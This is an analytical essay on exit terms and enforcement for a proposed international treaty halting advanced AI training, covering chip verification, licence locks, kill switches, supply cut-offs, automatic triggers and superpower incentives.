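Large data centres would be hard to hide even if a country refused inspections. Scher and colleagues think this is true of sites with more than 100,000 H100s, and that intelligence services could probably find ones a tenth of that size. Outsiders would struggle, though, to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues, but reasonable assurance requires cameras, inspectors or monitoring devices on the chips.

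A year's notice also has an advantage the table leaves out, which is that it gives a government more time to reconsider and voters more time to replace it. An American presidential term begins every 48 months, so a 12-month notice period that starts at a random time has a one-in-four chance of including an inauguration day. The chance is one in twelve for a four-month period and one in sixteen for a three-month period.

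### Three kinds of state

The results of the model of the decision to declare differ between states. If *E* is *L* − *V*, the extra harm that an exit adds to the harm of silence, then the threshold for *p* is *E* / (*B* + *V* + *E*), where *B* is the gain from compliance and *V* is the harm of silence. The values below are invented to show how the threshold moves.

| State accused | *B* | *V* | *E* | Threshold for *p* |
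|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with one foreign-owned data centre | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| State with a large AI industry and imported chips | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Leading AI power | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0.75 |

If the small state left, the body would lose little beyond a member and some dues. The body should declare its finding even if it thinks compliance is unlikely, and it could also press the home government of the company that owns the data centre.

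For the state that imports its chips, *E* is low because the other members can stop selling to it. If they couldn't, *E* might be 20, which would raise the threshold to 0.5. But Scher and colleagues say AI chips last a few years, and the run in the timeline takes less than four months, so cutting off supply would limit what the state could do later but wouldn't stop the run that provoked the halt. If one run could do most of the damage, 5 is too low for *E*.

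A leading power's exit could end the whole agreement, since its rivals would probably follow. Even the threat of human extinction does not by itself lower the chance of compliance needed to justify declaring a violation. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is zero if the power complies, 10 per cent if the body stays silent and 20 per cent if the power leaves and others race after it. The body should then declare a violation only if *p*, the chance that the power would comply after a declaration, is above 0.5, however terrible the catastrophe would be. If an exit would raise the risk only to 12 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.17. The threshold depends on how much worse an exit would be than silence, and people who agree about the danger of AI could disagree about that.

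The United States and China would rarely face the calculation under the MIRI draft, because each could block the declaration. The calculation would matter for a body like the earlier draft's 15-member council.

### Locks, switches and chips held abroad

Scher and colleagues mention three physical ways to make exit harder but leave them out of the draft's exit terms, which they describe as minimal. The most ambitious is a lock built into every new AI chip that keeps the chip working only while several governments renew its licence. If a state left, the others would stop renewing its licences, and the lock would still work if the state expelled its inspectors. With licences that lasted 30 days, a state that began the 117-day run on day 0 would find its chips disabled about a quarter of the way through.

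The technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues accept an earlier estimate that controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might take only months. Adding controls to existing chips might then take another year or two, provided inspectors knew where they were. A state would also have the chips in its own buildings throughout the notice period and could use that time to look for a way around the lock. China has also begun to make its own AI chips, which would be outside the system unless inspectors could watch the factories.

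Governments would also fear blackmail. Once a country's hospitals and banks relied on AI, a rival with a say over chip licences could threaten them during a trade dispute. Requiring approval from any three of five states, for example, would reduce that danger because no single rival could shut the chips down. But it would also let a country that left the agreement keep its chips running if three friendly states approved.

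A mutual shut-off switch would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. A government would have to decide to use it, whereas a licence expires if nobody acts. Each side would have a reason for restraint, because the other could retaliate. But in a crisis each might want to act first, especially if it doubted that its own switch would still work after an attack. The switch would also be an obvious target for hackers. Making the shutdown temporary would make a mistake less harmful, but a country that left the halt would then only have to wait or find a way to repair its chips.

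Article VII of the draft already allows remote deactivation of chips when nobody can verify what they are doing. But the Executive Council holds this power, and the United States and China, the two states that matter most, would both have to agree before the Council could use it. The power is therefore a serious threat to every state except those two.

The third idea is to keep important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Possession matters a great deal in such disputes, as it did when Japan kept its Pacific islands. Companies routinely rent computing power in distant data centres, but governments would not want to send military or intelligence work to a foreign site. A superpower that wanted its chips back would also put intense pressure on the host, and the host could itself leave the agreement and keep other countries'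 chips.

### Losing the supply of chips

Cutting off supply needs no new technology. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement, but would normally allow chip sales to each other. The council could also cap yearly production so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave. A few companies control the essential steps. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

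The threat of a chip cut-off would frighten most countries, but the United States has less to fear because it is home to Nvidia and has great influence over the other two firms. China has more to lose, but Washington already restricts what it can buy. Stan reported in September that even chips with export licences were not reaching China, and BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting. A state that already cannot buy the chips loses little by leaving. If joining restored China's supply, China would have something to lose. But Washington would then have to sell China the chips it now withholds, and accept that China could keep using them for years if it left without surrendering them.

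Scher and colleagues expect Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, to declare itself bound by the agreement without formally joining, as it has done with the NPT. But Article XV applies only to parties, so Taiwan could abandon its declaration without notice unless negotiators added separate terms.

### Obligations after exit

A rule like Article 127 of the Rome Statute would not cover training that began after a state had left. The MIRI draft tries to address this by requiring a withdrawing state to surrender its chips before it leaves and by keeping it subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

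One objection is that these provisions depend on force, and no government would readily bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but admit that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. The precedent would not help against the United States or China, which can each veto Security Council resolutions.

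Duties on individuals might last longer than duties on states. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments could consider making it a crime against humanity to deliberately seek superintelligence at the expense of everyone else. An executive who ignored a halt might then face trial under a later government, as Duterte did. But this would deter only people who expected to lose their political protection, and the trial would come long after the model was built.

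### Automatic triggers

Another remedy is an automatic trigger, which would start a halt as soon as a measurable event occurred, such as a model passing a test of dangerous ability. Because no official would decide whether to halt, a government could not influence that decision by threatening to leave, and nobody would have to estimate whether it was bluffing.

The MIRI draft makes some obligations partly automatic. Its ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP applies without a declaration, and a party that discovers such a run on its territory must report and halt it. Article VII also requires operators to switch off chips when the technical body cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work. But someone must still measure the run or judge that the evidence is insufficient, and a government can put pressure on that person. The IAEA's supposedly automatic referrals likewise depend on a decision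 by its Board.

A trigger can also be wrong. Finke observes that the conditions for ending a halt that are easiest to verify tend to be the least accurate, and the same must hold for conditions for starting one. Total FLOP is fairly easy to count but only a rough guide to danger. If the efficiency of algorithms kept tripling each year, then three years after negotiators set a FLOP limit, a training run at that limit would achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation when they set it. A trigger based on accidents would follow harm more closely, but Finke warns that someone who wanted to prolong a halt could stage incidents, and someone who wanted to start one could do the same.

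As a compromise, an AI agreement could borrow from the snapback procedure used against Iran, which no veto could stop. The trigger would start a halt, and both the United States and China would have to agree before it ended. This would take away each country's power under the present draft to prevent a halt, but would let either prolong one. The risk is that one of them would refuse to lift a halt until it got something unrelated in return.

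A time limit would reduce that risk and weaken the threat of exit. The MIRI draft already lets the technical body's director-general tighten the limits immediately in an emergency for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. If a halt expires after 30 or even 90 days, a state under a 12-month notice period cannot lawfully escape it by leaving. The state might still leave to avoid the next halt, and a determined state could ignore the current one, but a pause of a few weeks would give it less reason to do either. The draft would need to clarify whether each council member's general veto over the technical body applies during the 30 days, as it seems to.

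### Whether a superpower would sign

Critics of the MIRI draft doubt that any superpower would accept these terms. A superpower that did would give others a say over its most valuable technology and promise to disable its own data centres if it ever wanted full control again. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, when the United States alone had the bomb and was offering to give it up.

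In reply, Scher concedes that governments would probably negotiate the withdrawal terms heavily, and expresses little confidence in the particular terms in the draft. But Scher argues that neither refusing to sign nor leaving would look attractive if, as the draft assumes, at least some world leaders have become seriously worried about superintelligence. A country that joined could run existing AI models on supervised chips, while one that stayed out would get no chips or risk having others disrupt its work.

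This reply is persuasive for most countries but much less so for the United States and China, because they would lead the coalition that denies chips to everyone else. If one of them refused, only the other could effectively penalize it. The reply is also about how governments feel when they sign, and exit terms matter most after those feelings have changed. Two presidents in a row reversed American policy on the WHO on their first day in office. A president who did not share a predecessor's fear of superintelligence would see mainly the halt's drawbacks.

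Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they sketch a slower route. The two countries would first issue joint declarations and share some information, then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. Each government could see whether the other kept small promises before making larger ones itself, but until the final agreement took effect, either could leave without giving notice or giving up any chips.
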